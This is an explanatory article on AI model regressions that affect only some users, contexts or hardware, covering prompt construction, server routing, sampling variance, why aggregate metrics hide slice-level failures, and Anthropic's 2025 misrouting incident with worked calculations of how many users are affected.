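# AI model regressions that affect only some users, contexts or hardware

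## How a deployed model serves a request, and what counts as a regression

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps changing after its release. The company that runs it swaps in newer versions, rewrites the instructions that accompany every conversation, moves work onto other chips and tunes its servers for speed. When a change to the model, its settings or its serving system makes the replies worse, engineers call the drop in quality a regression. Many regressions affect all users. A confined regression affects only an identifiable part of the traffic, such as conversations in one language or replies from one kind of chip.

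A request passes through several layers of software and hardware before the user gets a reply, and a fault in any layer can affect some requests but not others. Following a question through these layers shows where two people who type it into the same app can have different experiences.

### What the product adds to the question

The model rarely receives the user's question alone. The product's code first builds a prompt, the full text the model works on. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the order of the prompt in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The prompt starts with a system message, whose content OpenAI's servers control. It then defines the tools the model may use, gives the product's standing instructions for that model, and describes what the assistant may do to files and the network. After that, it includes any instructions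 from the user's settings file, more instructions that the program gathers from several places, and the current folder and command shell. The user's question comes last.

So our two people's prompts may run to thousands of words and have only one line in common, and neither person can see all of the rest. According to OpenAI's developer documentation on prompt caching, the system message is hidden, and changing the reasoning effort (how long the model works on a problem before it answers) can rewrite the instructions in it. The product usually chooses that effort for the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, picks a default point between longer thinking and faster replies and sends it with each request, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A user who has changed the default is therefore served differently from one who has kept it.

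Feature flags, which are switches that turn a change on for chosen users or servers, add more variety, and they tend to accumulate. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's Codex team audited its flags, it removed over 60 and began removing 80 more. Twenty independent on-off flags allow about a million combinations, too many to test one by one.

Codex also sends the whole conversation history with every new message, so the prompt grows as the conversation does. The model's context window, the largest amount of text it can take into account at once, limits this growth. The window covers the reply as well as the prompt. When a conversation nears the limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. One of our two people may be asking a first question, while the other asks the same question after Codex has compacted a long conversation.

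One user message can also trigger many calls to the model. If the model requests a tool, for example to open a file, the product runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. Bolin notes that a single turn might involve hundreds of tool calls. It therefore helps to distinguish requests, sessions and users. A request is one call to the model, a session is a run of calls in one conversation, and a user is the person or account behind them. A fault that affects one request in a hundred may affect a much larger share of sessions.

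### Tokens, server pools and chips

The request next reaches the provider's API, the interface through which products use the model. Software there converts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words that the model handles as numbers. The average number of bytes per token varies by language. *Token-Budget-Aware Pool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Inference* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives averages of about 4.5 bytes of text per token for English prose, 3.5 for computer code and 2.0 for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A 9,000-byte message is therefore about 2,000 tokens in English and 4,500 in Chinese.

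A load balancer, the program that distributes requests among servers, then picks a machine. Providers often group their machines into server pools, each with its own configuration, mostly because of memory. While a model works on a conversation, the server keeps intermediate results for every token so far. By Chen and colleagues' formula, Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, needs about 330 kilobytes per token, or 21 gigabytes for a conversation of 64,000 tokens and under 3 gigabytes for one of 8,000, on chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A server that reserves room for 64,000 tokens per conversation can hold only an eighth as many conversations as one that reserves room for 8,000. Yet in a record of traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud, 80% of requests fit within 2,000 tokens and 92% within 8,000.

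Chen and colleagues therefore propose two pools, one for short requests and one for long. Their router divides the length of the text in bytes by the average bytes per token for that kind of text, adds the longest reply that the request allows, and compares the sum with a threshold of 8,192 tokens to choose a pool. If that pool is overloaded and the other can take the request, the router sends it there instead. In their simulations, the split needed 17 to 39% fewer chips. Their design is only a proposal, but separate pools for short and long contexts are used in practice, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) mentions.

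Length is one of several things that decide where a request goes. Providers save the work a server has done on the opening part of a prompt so that later requests with the same opening need not repeat it. OpenAI keeps this saved work on individual machines and routes requests based on how busy each machine is, the customer's organisation and region, and a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of the first tokens after the hidden message, including tool definitions. Two people who ask the same question with different tools may well end up on different machines. Some providers also use sticky routing, which sends later requests in a conversation to the server that handled the earlier ones.

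The server passes the work to accelerators, the chips that run the model. Anthropic uses three families of accelerators: NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Each family needs its own optimisations, though the company says it holds all three to strict standards of equivalence. Its models are too large for one chip, so each runs across tens of chips or more. Anthropic sells access through its own API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. A request's serving path is the combination of server, chip, compiled code and settings that handles it.

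Serving can affect a model's replies even when nothing is broken, because chips round numbers and the rounding depends on how the work is arranged. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a peer-reviewed paper, reports significant differences in replies after changes to the number of GPUs, the GPU version or the batch size, which is the number of requests a server processes together. In models that reason at length, a tiny difference in an early token can change the whole chain of reasoning. A different reply is not necessarily worse, but the paper also reports effects on accuracy.

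### Sampling, and why one conversation proves little

Generation has two phases, which Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* calls prefill and decode. In prefill, the server processes the whole prompt. In decode, it produces the reply one token at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server samples one, meaning it picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities. Providers usually exclude the least likely tokens. Anthropic typically keeps only the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to 0.99 or 0.999. The server turns the tokens back into text as the model generates them, so the reply appears gradually.

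Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so one different draw can change the rest of the reply. If the most likely token has a probability of 99% at every step of a 200-token reply, the chance of drawing it every time is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Identical prompts therefore routinely give different replies even when nothing is faulty.

Some models let developers reduce this randomness through a setting called temperature. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that even then, commercial APIs do not return the same text every time, mainly because the load on the server varies, which changes the batch size (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some newer models no longer offer the setting. Claude 5 Sonnet, for example, ignores it, according to OpenRouter's *Claude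 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

All this makes a small loss of quality very hard to see from inside one conversation. Suppose an update raises a model's error rate on a certain kind of question from 10% to 13%. That is a serious loss for a provider with millions of requests. But a user who gets one wrong answer has almost no evidence of the change, because a wrong answer is only 1.3 times as likely under the worse version as under the better one. Remembering that the same question went well last week adds little.

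### Regressions, slices and aggregate metrics

Because individual replies vary so much, a regression has to be defined carefully. One option is to look at single test cases for negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) similarly defines a regression as a strict loss of prior capability. It tested models as judges of whether a search result is relevant to a query. Upgrading from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 produced a regression rate of 6.7%, but going back to the older model would have lost 21.8% of the newer one's correct judgements, so the upgrade was clearly worthwhile even though it broke some cases.

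Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found much the same in five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which they used to classify online comments and discussions as toxic or not. Across pairs of older and newer versions, 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where overall accuracy rose, at least one prediction that had been right became wrong. Random variation accounts for some of these regressions but probably not most, since 63.8% of them fell on inputs that a model labeled the same way every time when the team ran them twenty times. The models are long out of date, but the pattern seems to persist, and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) still cites it as a reason why better overall scores do not guarantee that a given application will keep working. The paper also notes that providers seldom disclose what an update made worse.

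If a single flip counted as a regression, almost every update would fail. The usual alternative is an aggregate metric, averaged over all traffic or a whole test set, but a small group can do badly while the average hardly moves. Google's handbook chapter *Canarying Releases* gives an example in which a 20% error rate on 5% of traffic comes to 1% overall.

Ma and colleagues argue for testing at a level in between, the slice, which is a subset of requests that share a property such as language, input length or chip type. Their proposed regression test computes the metric for each slice and fails only if it changes by more than a set threshold. In their set of GitHub discussions, 90% of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up 42.5% of the set. (This pattern would also appear if newer versions had simply become less likely to label text toxic, so it may not mean that they understood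 toxicity less well.) *CASPER* (2026), a regression-testing method, adopts the argument for slices and adds that the cases in a slice should be related in meaning and that the model should do uniformly well or uniformly badly on them. Otherwise a slice's average can hide differences between cases, as the full average can.

A regression must also have a cause in the system. If success rates fall because users bring harder problems, that is not a regression. A deliberate tradeoff still counts, such as when a provider accepts slightly weaker answers in return for speed.

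### Checks before and during a release

Providers test changes to their models, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's process. It starts with offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. The company treats the scores as a proxy for usefulness to real users. Staff with long experience of model behaviour then talk to the new version, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations follow, mostly aimed at harm by malicious users, and for the most capable models testers also attack the system to find weaknesses. Finally, the company runs a small A/B test, randomly assigning some users to the new version and comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

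Anthropic uses similar checks: benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks by engineers. Changes to its product code go through code review, automated tests of single components and of the whole program, and daily use by its own staff. Staff do not always run the same build as the public, and Anthropic has said it wants more of them to.

Many providers then use a canary release, which applies a change to a small share of traffic first while engineers watch for problems. Google recommends comparing the canary side by side with a control, the part of the service that still runs the old version. Comparing the same servers before and after the change can't separate its effect from anything else that happened in the meantime. Google also advises judging the canary on perhaps a dozen metrics at most, and for an ordinary web service it favours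 error codes and response times. These metrics work poorly for a language model, because a poor answer can arrive as quickly as a good one, with the same success code. Ratings and usage figures fill this gap, but they are also averages, and a canary group with few requests of the affected kind may not reveal the problem.

The layers a request passes through divide traffic in at least six ways, and a fault can affect some groups but not others within any of these divisions.

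| Traffic divides by | Typical groups | How a fault could stay inside one group |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Server pools, regions, cloud platforms | One pool has a wrong setting, and only requests that the load balancer sends there meet it |
| Hardware | GPUs, TPUs, Trainium; older and newer chips | The compiled code for one chip type contains an error that the code for other chips lacks |
| Input length | Short prompts, long prompts, compacted sessions | The fault appears only beyond a number of tokens that most requests never reach |
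| Language | English, Chinese, computer code | A change helps English text and harms a language that the tests barely cover |
| Experiment group | Arms of an A/B test, accounts with a feature flag on | Only the chosen accounts run the new code or settings |
| Client version | App releases, operating systems | One release of the app builds the prompt wrongly, and users of other releases send a sound one |

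## Why an average hides a failure in a small share of traffic

Suppose a change raises the failure rate from 5% to 10% in a slice that makes up 1% of a provider's traffic, while the rate for all other requests stays at 5%. The overall failure rate then rises from 5.00% to 5.05%. An engineer who sees this on a chart will probably take it for noise, because a rise that small usually is.

### The dilution formula

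The overall rate is an average of the slices' rates in which each slice counts in proportion to its share of traffic. If the shares are w₁, w₂ and so on, and the failure rates are f₁, f₂ and so on, then

overall rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

When only one slice changes, subtracting the old total from the new one removes every other term, which leaves

change in the overall rate = the slice's share of traffic × the change within the slice.

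Suppose a provider handles a million requests a day and 5% of them fail. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 10% in a slice that makes up 1% of traffic, the overall rate rises by 0.01 × 5 percentage points, or 0.05 points. The slice's 10,000 requests used to produce 500 failures and now produce 1,000, while the daily total goes from 50,000 to 50,500. Even if every request in the slice failed, the overall rate would only reach 5.95%.

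The formula also shows why the overall figure is hard to interpret when it does move. A rise of 0.05 points could come from a 1% slice that got 5 points worse, from a 0.1% slice that got 50 points worse, or from a change of 0.05 points for everybody. Nobody would notice the last of these, while users in the 0.1% slice would find the product close to unusable. (How many requests it takes to detect such a change at all is a separate calculation, which comes later.)

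The first of Anthropic's 2025 faults initially affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. If it had raised the failure rate of those requests by ten percentage points, the model's average failure rate would have risen by 0.08 points.

A median is even less sensitive than an average, since it can stay the same while the worst-affected few per cent get much worse. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said in July 2026 that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol his team had focused on average and median usage and had missed cases of much higher usage in the long tail. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports this remark and gives token counts that follow the same pattern. On a test of instruction following, median tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, from 992 to 1,118. The 95th percentile, which only one request in twenty exceeds, rose by 68%, from 3,339 to 5,613.

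Providers' public figures have the same limitation. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident notice on the company's status site, states that OpenAI reports availability "at an aggregate level across all tiers, models and error types". An individual customer's availability may differ depending on their subscription tier, the model and the API features they use. Availability also does not measure how good the answers are, and neither do the error codes that engineers watch during a canary release.

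### A test set has its own weights

An offline evaluation score is also an average, but it weights each slice by its share of test questions rather than its share of traffic. If the test set has no questions from a slice, a regression there doesn't change the score, even if the slice is 30% of real traffic.

Slices that do appear in a test may have little effect on its average. Xu and Wu asked three successive OpenAI models 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge. Science and engineering supplied 315 of the questions, law six and sociology one. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the total rose by 2.3 points, while accuracy on military science fell from 54.5% to 27.0%. Only four questions were about military science, so by the dilution formula that fall took 0.22 points off the total. Four questions are also far too few to show that the newer model knew less about the subject,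 and accuracy on them rose 16 points in the next version. A team that relied on the model for such questions could have learned little from the test either way.

Damage can also go undetected when a question is too easy or too hard. Xu and Wu sampled 30 questions from MMLU-Pro, a widely used benchmark, and found only 2 on which any of the three models scored between 10% and 90% over repeated attempts. On each of the other 28, every model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong, and a slightly damaged model would probably score about the same.

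Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, gave the name hidden stratification to data that contains unrecognised subsets of cases, which can affect a model's performance. They examined a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays and had an overall AUC of 0.87. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist reviewing the errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then scored the two groups separately and got an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

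In that test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated. The patients in danger were in the other 20%.

The same paper covers a hip-fracture model that caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. Based on the published figures, the model caught about 99.1% of all other fractures, so it missed cervical fractures roughly ten times as often. Because cervical fractures were only 13% of the total, this lowered the overall detection rate by about one percentage point. Across their datasets, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets, which they attributed to rarity, poor labels, subtle visual signs and misleading cues such as the drain.

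These models were weak on the affected groups from the start, so the weaknesses were not regressions, but an average hides both kinds of failure in the same way. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for separate evaluation on relevant subsets and describes this as an important requirement for approval by the FDA, the US regulator. It also points out that testers need recorded information to tell the subsets apart. Testers often lack this information. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the failures that matter clinically do not always match the information that developers have, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about image properties that clinical logs leave out.

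### Gains elsewhere cancel the losses

The dilution formula assumes that performance outside the slice stays the same. But a model update changes performance a little almost everywhere, and improvements elsewhere can completely hide a loss in the slice. Negative flips show this. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares pairs of open models on several benchmarks. The table shows its results on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions for the update from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. The counts in the second row are approximate because they are calculated from the published gain of 2.1 points.

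| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 880 | 365 | 1,245 |
| Old model wrong | 428 | 1,327 | 1,755 |
| Total | 1,308 | 1,692 | 3,000 |

Accuracy rose from 41.5% to 43.6%. The new model gained 428 questions and lost 365, and the score shows only the difference of 63.

Published rates of negative flips use two denominators. Yan and colleagues, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), divide by all cases, which gives 12.2% here. Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old model got right, which gives 29.3%. By their measure, the rate stayed between 24.7% and 29.3% for all five main updates they tried on this benchmark, including one that raised accuracy by 14.2 points. Some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses by the old model, since the questions are multiple-choice.

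An update can change many individual results while barely changing the average. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) found negative flips, cases where the new model does worse than the old one, in many updates. On some tasks the rate was above 60%, and flips were more common where the overall gain was smaller. The highest rates probably overstate the harm, because some tasks, such as summarization, are scored on a continuous scale, which is more sensitive to small changes than a mark of right or wrong.

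These counts could partly reflect chance, since replies vary from run to run. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) addressed this by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Most questions showed no reliable change, partly because over half were at the floor or the ceiling. Among the questions at neither extreme, 34% reliably improved and 28% reliably got worse.

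Xu and Wu gave each model 50 attempts per question on 900 questions. They counted a question as regressed only if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was statistically significant. To check for false positives, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and reran the analysis, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no false changes. In all nine combinations of update and benchmark, some questions reliably improved and others reliably got worse. Where the average rose, between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions had regressed. These shares are probably higher than on ordinary traffic, because Xu and Wu picked benchmarks on which the models still had room to move. Single attempts were a poor guide to which questions had regressed. Of 175 flips from right to wrong in single attempts, 87 were on questions that had reliably regressed, and 8 were on questions that had improved.

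Scattered flips like these amount to a confined regression only if the losses are concentrated in one group, which sometimes happens. In Cacioli's tests, the newer Llama got worse at physics and the newer Qwen got worse at law, although both scored higher overall. *Test Before You Deploy* describes a manual trial in which tasks that asked for structured data drifted more than SQL and authentication code did between versions of Claude, but the trial used only 25 prompts, too few to support a stronger conclusion.

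Whether a regression affects users can also depend on what they do with the reply. On the instruction-following test, Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under Xu and Wu's strict rules, but only 0.04 points below when they allowed small differences in format. A person reading the replies would hardly have noticed the change, but a program that expects an exact format would have broken more often. A provider that scored its tests loosely would have recorded almost no loss.

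Changing a prompt can similarly improve results on some tasks and worsen them on others. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found that firmer instructions about output format improved data extraction for two small open models. But when general rules were added to the user's prompt, one of the models followed its instructions on citing sources and on content in only 9 of 30 cases, down from 26. With 30 cases per task, the figures are rough, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance.

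### A change in the mix of traffic

The formula also assumes that each slice keeps its share of traffic. When shares change, the average can move in the opposite direction from every slice in it, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reprints a classic comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment B succeeded in 83% of cases and treatment A in 78%, yet A did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). A's overall rate was lower because large stones are harder to treat, and 263 of its 350 patients had them, compared with 80 of B's 350.

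The same thing can happen to a chatbot's failure rate. In this invented example, a provider's traffic consists of short questions, which rarely fail, and coding tasks, which fail often.

| | Before | Both slices get worse, fewer coding tasks | No regression, more coding tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 80% of traffic, 2% fail | 90% of traffic, 3% fail | 70% of traffic, 2% fail |
| Coding tasks | 20% of traffic, 20% fail | 10% of traffic, 24% fail | 30% of traffic, 20% fail |
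| Overall failure rate | 5.6% | 5.1% | 7.4% |

In the middle column, the model has got worse at everything, but the overall figure has improved. In the last column, the overall figure looks alarming even though nothing is wrong with the model. A regression may even cause the shift in traffic that hides it, if the people it affects give up and send fewer requests.

The usual remedy is to hold the mix fixed. Weighting the middle column's failure rates by the old shares gives 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 24% = 7.2%, which is worse than 5.6%. This works only if the provider already knows which slices to separate and has recorded which requests belong to each.

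The two arms of an A/B test can receive different mixes of traffic, even though random assignment is supposed to prevent this. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes an online advertising experiment in which people who rarely made purchases were more likely to land in the group with the new algorithm. Conversion looked similar in the two groups, and only a comparison within segments showed that the new algorithm did better. Changing the split during a test can also cause the paradox. *Best of Three Worlds* (2024) describes software that kept moving traffic towards whichever of two marketing messages was ahead. Message A had the higher running average, although B did better on most days. A staged rollout that raises the new version's share from day to day can distort a comparison in the same way if engineers pool the days.

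### The model recovers from its mistakes

A score can stay level even when the test set includes the affected cases and no gains elsewhere offset the losses. Anthropic said its evaluations missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding assistant that writes a syntax error will usually see the error message and correct the line. If the evaluation only checks whether the finished program passes its tests, the mistake doesn't lower the score.

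In a hypothetical example, a task takes 20 steps, the model makes an error at 1% of steps and recovers from 95% of its errors, and 30% of tasks fail for unrelated reasons. Errors at different steps are independent. A fault then triples the error rate to 3% of steps. The share of tasks with at least one error rises from 18% to 46%, but the success rate only falls from 69.3% to 67.9%. If the fault affects only 1% of traffic, the overall success rate falls by about 0.014 percentage points.

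The user's experience follows the 46% more closely than the 67.9%. Each recovery uses time and tokens, and anyone watching the session sees every mistake. That may be one reason users complained about Claude while the benchmarks looked normal. Customers whose software uses the first reply directly get no benefit from recovery, because the model never gets a second step.

Anthropic gave other reasons, including that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It has since developed tests that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

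### When the average is the right guide

You can calculate the total number of failures by multiplying the average failure rate across all traffic by the number of requests, but you can't get that total from the rate for a single slice of traffic. If every failure does about the same harm, the average is the right measure of how much harm a change does.

Suppose the change that raised the 1% slice's failure rate from 5% to 10% also lowered the rate for the rest of the traffic from 5% to 4.8%. Out of a million requests a day, the slice would have 500 more failures and the rest would have 1,980 fewer. Holding the change back would prevent the 500 extra failures in the slice but lose the larger reduction elsewhere.

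Poor performance on a subgroup sometimes matters little. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model for bone and joint X-rays had an AUC of 0.76 on degenerative joint disease, compared with 0.91 overall. They judged this unlikely to matter clinically because the condition is rarely a significant or unexpected finding.

Reverting only the affected cases doesn't reliably help either. Sheng and Lu picked the 10% of requests that looked most likely to have regressed and sent them back to the old model. This raises accuracy only if it restores more correct answers than it discards. In three trials, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, and the gain came on a set of only 164 programming problems.

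The case for the average has two weaknesses. First, some failures are more harmful than others, and the most harmful ones may well sit in the small group, as the untreated patients did in the pneumothorax data. Second, the average does not show how failures are distributed among people. Hardly anyone will notice five hundred extra failures a day if they are spread over all users, but they might instead fall on a few hundred customers, who can then no longer rely on the product.

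A trade-off exists only when the same change causes both the gain and the loss and engineers cannot separate them, as with a new model that is better at science and worse at law. If a server pool that handles 1% of requests has a wrong setting, engineers can correct it without making the other 99% worse. No benefit offsets the harm, and the small share of affected traffic only makes the fault harder to find.

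## Routing errors and the users who keep hitting the same faulty server

Suppose a badly configured server pool answers 1% of requests, and every user sends 50 requests in a week. If the load balancer picks a pool independently for each request, about 40% of users get at least one reply from the bad pool. If it keeps each user on one pool all week, only 1% of users reach the bad pool, but all 50 of their replies come from it. The failure rate averaged over all requests is the same either way. Most real systems fall between these two cases, because providers have good reason to send a conversation back to the server that handled it before.

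### Why a conversation returns to the same server

Codex resends the whole history with every message, so reusing earlier work saves more computation as a conversation grows. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a server that starts from scratch every time processes 1,000 tokens on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and 20,000 on the twentieth, or 210,000 in all. A server that keeps its results from earlier turns, which is called prompt caching, processes only the new tokens, 20,000 in all. The reuse stops at the first changed token, because the results for each token depend on everything before it.

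OpenAI's developer guide *Prompt Caching 201* describes a test in which caching made the first token of the reply arrive 7% faster on prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% faster on prompts of more than 150,000. A request gets this benefit only if it reaches the machine that holds the saved results. One coding company raised its cache hit rate from 60% to 87% by labelling related requests with a shared key, which makes OpenAI's router more likely to send them to the same machine. But when requests with the same opening and key exceed about 15 a minute, OpenAI spreads the excess over other machines.

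*CacheRoute* (Cheng, 2026) explains why a load balancer that ignores the cache wastes so much work. If a customer sends λ requests a minute and the balancer spreads them evenly over R servers, each server receives one of that customer's requests every R/λ minutes on average. With 30 servers and one request a minute, the average interval is 30 minutes. OpenAI typically keeps cached results for its older models in memory for only 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, so they would usually be gone before the customer's next request reached the same server. Adding servers makes the interval longer.

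Strict stickiness has a drawback too, because some customers send far more requests than others and their servers develop queues. Cheng, of Meta, compared several routing methods on 60 NVIDIA chips, using artificial traffic modelled on a customer-support service. With a cache-blind balancer, 64.1% of prompt tokens were already in the cache. Strict stickiness raised this to 87.3%, but at 100 requests a second the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 8.5 seconds for a first token, compared with 5.7 seconds under the blind balancer. Cheng's own method uses a precomputed table that assigns each busy customer to a server group to even out the expected load. It raised the cached share to 93.2% and cut the wait to 1.8 seconds.

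A table like this also settles who suffers from a fault. In the main experiment every customer in the table had exactly one of 30 server groups, so a bad setting on one group would have spoiled every reply to the customers assigned to it and none to the others. When Cheng recalculated the table from scratch after traffic had drifted, 94.5% of the assignments changed. Had one group been faulty, nearly all its victims would have recovered at that moment and a new set of customers would have started to complain. (Cheng advises against recalculating so freely, but only because the caches then have to refill.)

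How consistently a user reaches the same server varies with load. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a commercial platform that hosts thousands of models. The platform's router picks the few least busy servers, then chooses the one likely to hold the most reusable work. When load was low, it sent most of one heavy user's requests to a single server, but when load was high, it spread them over many. A faulty server on such a platform would therefore affect more users at busy times, but each of them less severely. Almost all reuse (99%) came within 15 minutes of the previous request, so there is little benefit in sending a user back to the same machine after a long break.

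### Anthropic's misrouted requests

Separate pools for short and long requests save memory and make the servers faster and more reliable. In simulations by Liu, He and colleagues (2026), reported in *Dual-Pool Token-Budget Routing for Cost-Efficient and Reliable LLM Serving*, servers limited to about 8,000 tokens handled 11.2 requests a second each, while servers that accepted about 65,000 handled 2.8. Splitting the fleet also reduced preemption, in which a server that runs short of memory interrupts a half-finished reply. Near full load, the preemption rate fell from 47.3% to 8.7%.

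Liu and colleagues consider it much worse to send a long request to the short pool than a short request to the long pool. They argue that the first mistake causes preemption, whereas the second "merely wastes some throughput". Their router therefore sends borderline requests to the long pool, along with overflow from a busy short pool. This is safe as long as both pools produce equally good replies. At Anthropic in August 2025 they did not, and short requests misrouted to the long pool got worse replies for six weeks.

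Anthropic was then preparing to raise Claude Sonnet 4's context window from 200,000 tokens to a million, and had set up some servers for the larger window. On August 5, a routing error began sending some short requests to those servers, initially affecting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the misrouted requests got worse replies, but did not say how much worse they were or why servers set up for long inputs would do badly on short ones.

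Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. On August 29 a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent many more short requests to the million-token servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, twenty times the initial share. Complaints had spiked on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change. Two unrelated faults on its TPU servers, which began on August 25 and 26, made the problem harder to diagnose.

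The fault was much rarer on the cloud platforms that resell Claude. Misrouted requests on Amazon Bedrock peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic from August 12. On Google's Vertex AI they stayed below 0.0004%, or one request in 250,000, between August 27 and September 16. The starting dates fit the launch of the million-token context window on each platform, which was August 12 for Bedrock, according to AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025), and August 26 for Vertex AI, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* (2025). Presumably neither platform had many million-token servers before then, so few requests could be misrouted to them.

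Anthropic deployed a fix to the routing logic on September 4, 30 days after the error began. The rollout had finished on Anthropic's own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, and on Bedrock by September 18.

Anthropic's routing is sticky, so a conversation that had reached a wrong server was likely to return there for follow-up requests. Two users could therefore accurately report opposite experiences. Anthropic called the reports it received confusing and contradictory, and said the degradation looked random. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the servers that handle real traffic, and says these tests should catch errors like this one.

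Anthropic also reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. This figure and the 16% of requests cover different things, so dividing one by the other (16/30, or 53%) does not show how often affected users got a bad reply.

| Figure | Share of what | When |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All Sonnet 4 requests | From August 5, initially |
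| 16% | All Sonnet 4 requests | One hour on August 31 |
| 30% | Claude Code users who made requests | "This period", with no dates given |
| 0.18% | Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock | Peak, counting from August 12 |
| Under 0.0004% | Requests on Vertex AI | August 27 to September 16 |

The 16% is the share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted in a single hour, including requests from products other than Claude Code. The 30% is a share of all active Claude Code users, some of whom may mainly have used other models, and it counts anyone who had at least one message misrouted over a longer period. A heavy user counts once in the 30% but contributes thousands of requests to the 16%. Because of these differences, dividing one figure by the other doesn't give a meaningful rate for any group of users.

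### From the share of requests to the share of users

The two kinds of figure can be related if you know how the load balancer chooses servers. Let p be the share of requests that go to faulty servers and n the number of requests a user makes. Each request has a probability of 1 − p of reaching a sound server. If the load balancer chooses independently every time, all n requests reach sound servers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share of users who meet the fault at least once is

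1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each request has a 0.8% chance (Anthropic's initial figure) of reaching a faulty server, and each user makes 50 independently routed requests, then 0.992⁵⁰ = 66.9% of users never reach one and 33% reach one at least once. Counting every reply from a faulty server as bad, users get 50 × 0.008 = 0.4 bad replies on average, or about 1.2 per affected user (0.4 / 0.33).

If each user's 50 requests form ten sessions of five, and the load balancer picks a server once per session, it makes ten random choices per user instead of 50. The share of users who encounter the fault is then 1 − 0.992¹⁰, or 7.7%. Each bad choice leads to five bad replies, so affected users get about 5.2 bad replies each on average. If the load balancer picks once per user, only 0.8% of users encounter the fault, but all 50 of their replies are bad.

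The table applies this to 20,000 users, who make a million requests between them and get 8,000 bad replies in every row.

| The load balancer picks a server | Users with at least one bad reply | Average bad replies per affected user | Users with five or more bad replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every request | about 6,600 (33%) | 1.2 | about 1 |
| Once per five-request session | about 1,540 (7.7%) | 5.2 | about 1,540 |
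| Once per user | 160 (0.8%) | 50 | 160 |

The share of users affected times the number of bad replies each of them gets is always np, here 0.4. Stickiness therefore leaves the total number of bad replies unchanged but concentrates them on fewer people. The last column shows that it can raise or lower the number of serious cases. With a fresh choice for every request, only about one user in 20,000 gets five bad replies. Choosing once per session raises this to 1,540 users, while choosing once per user lowers it to 160, whose replies are all bad.

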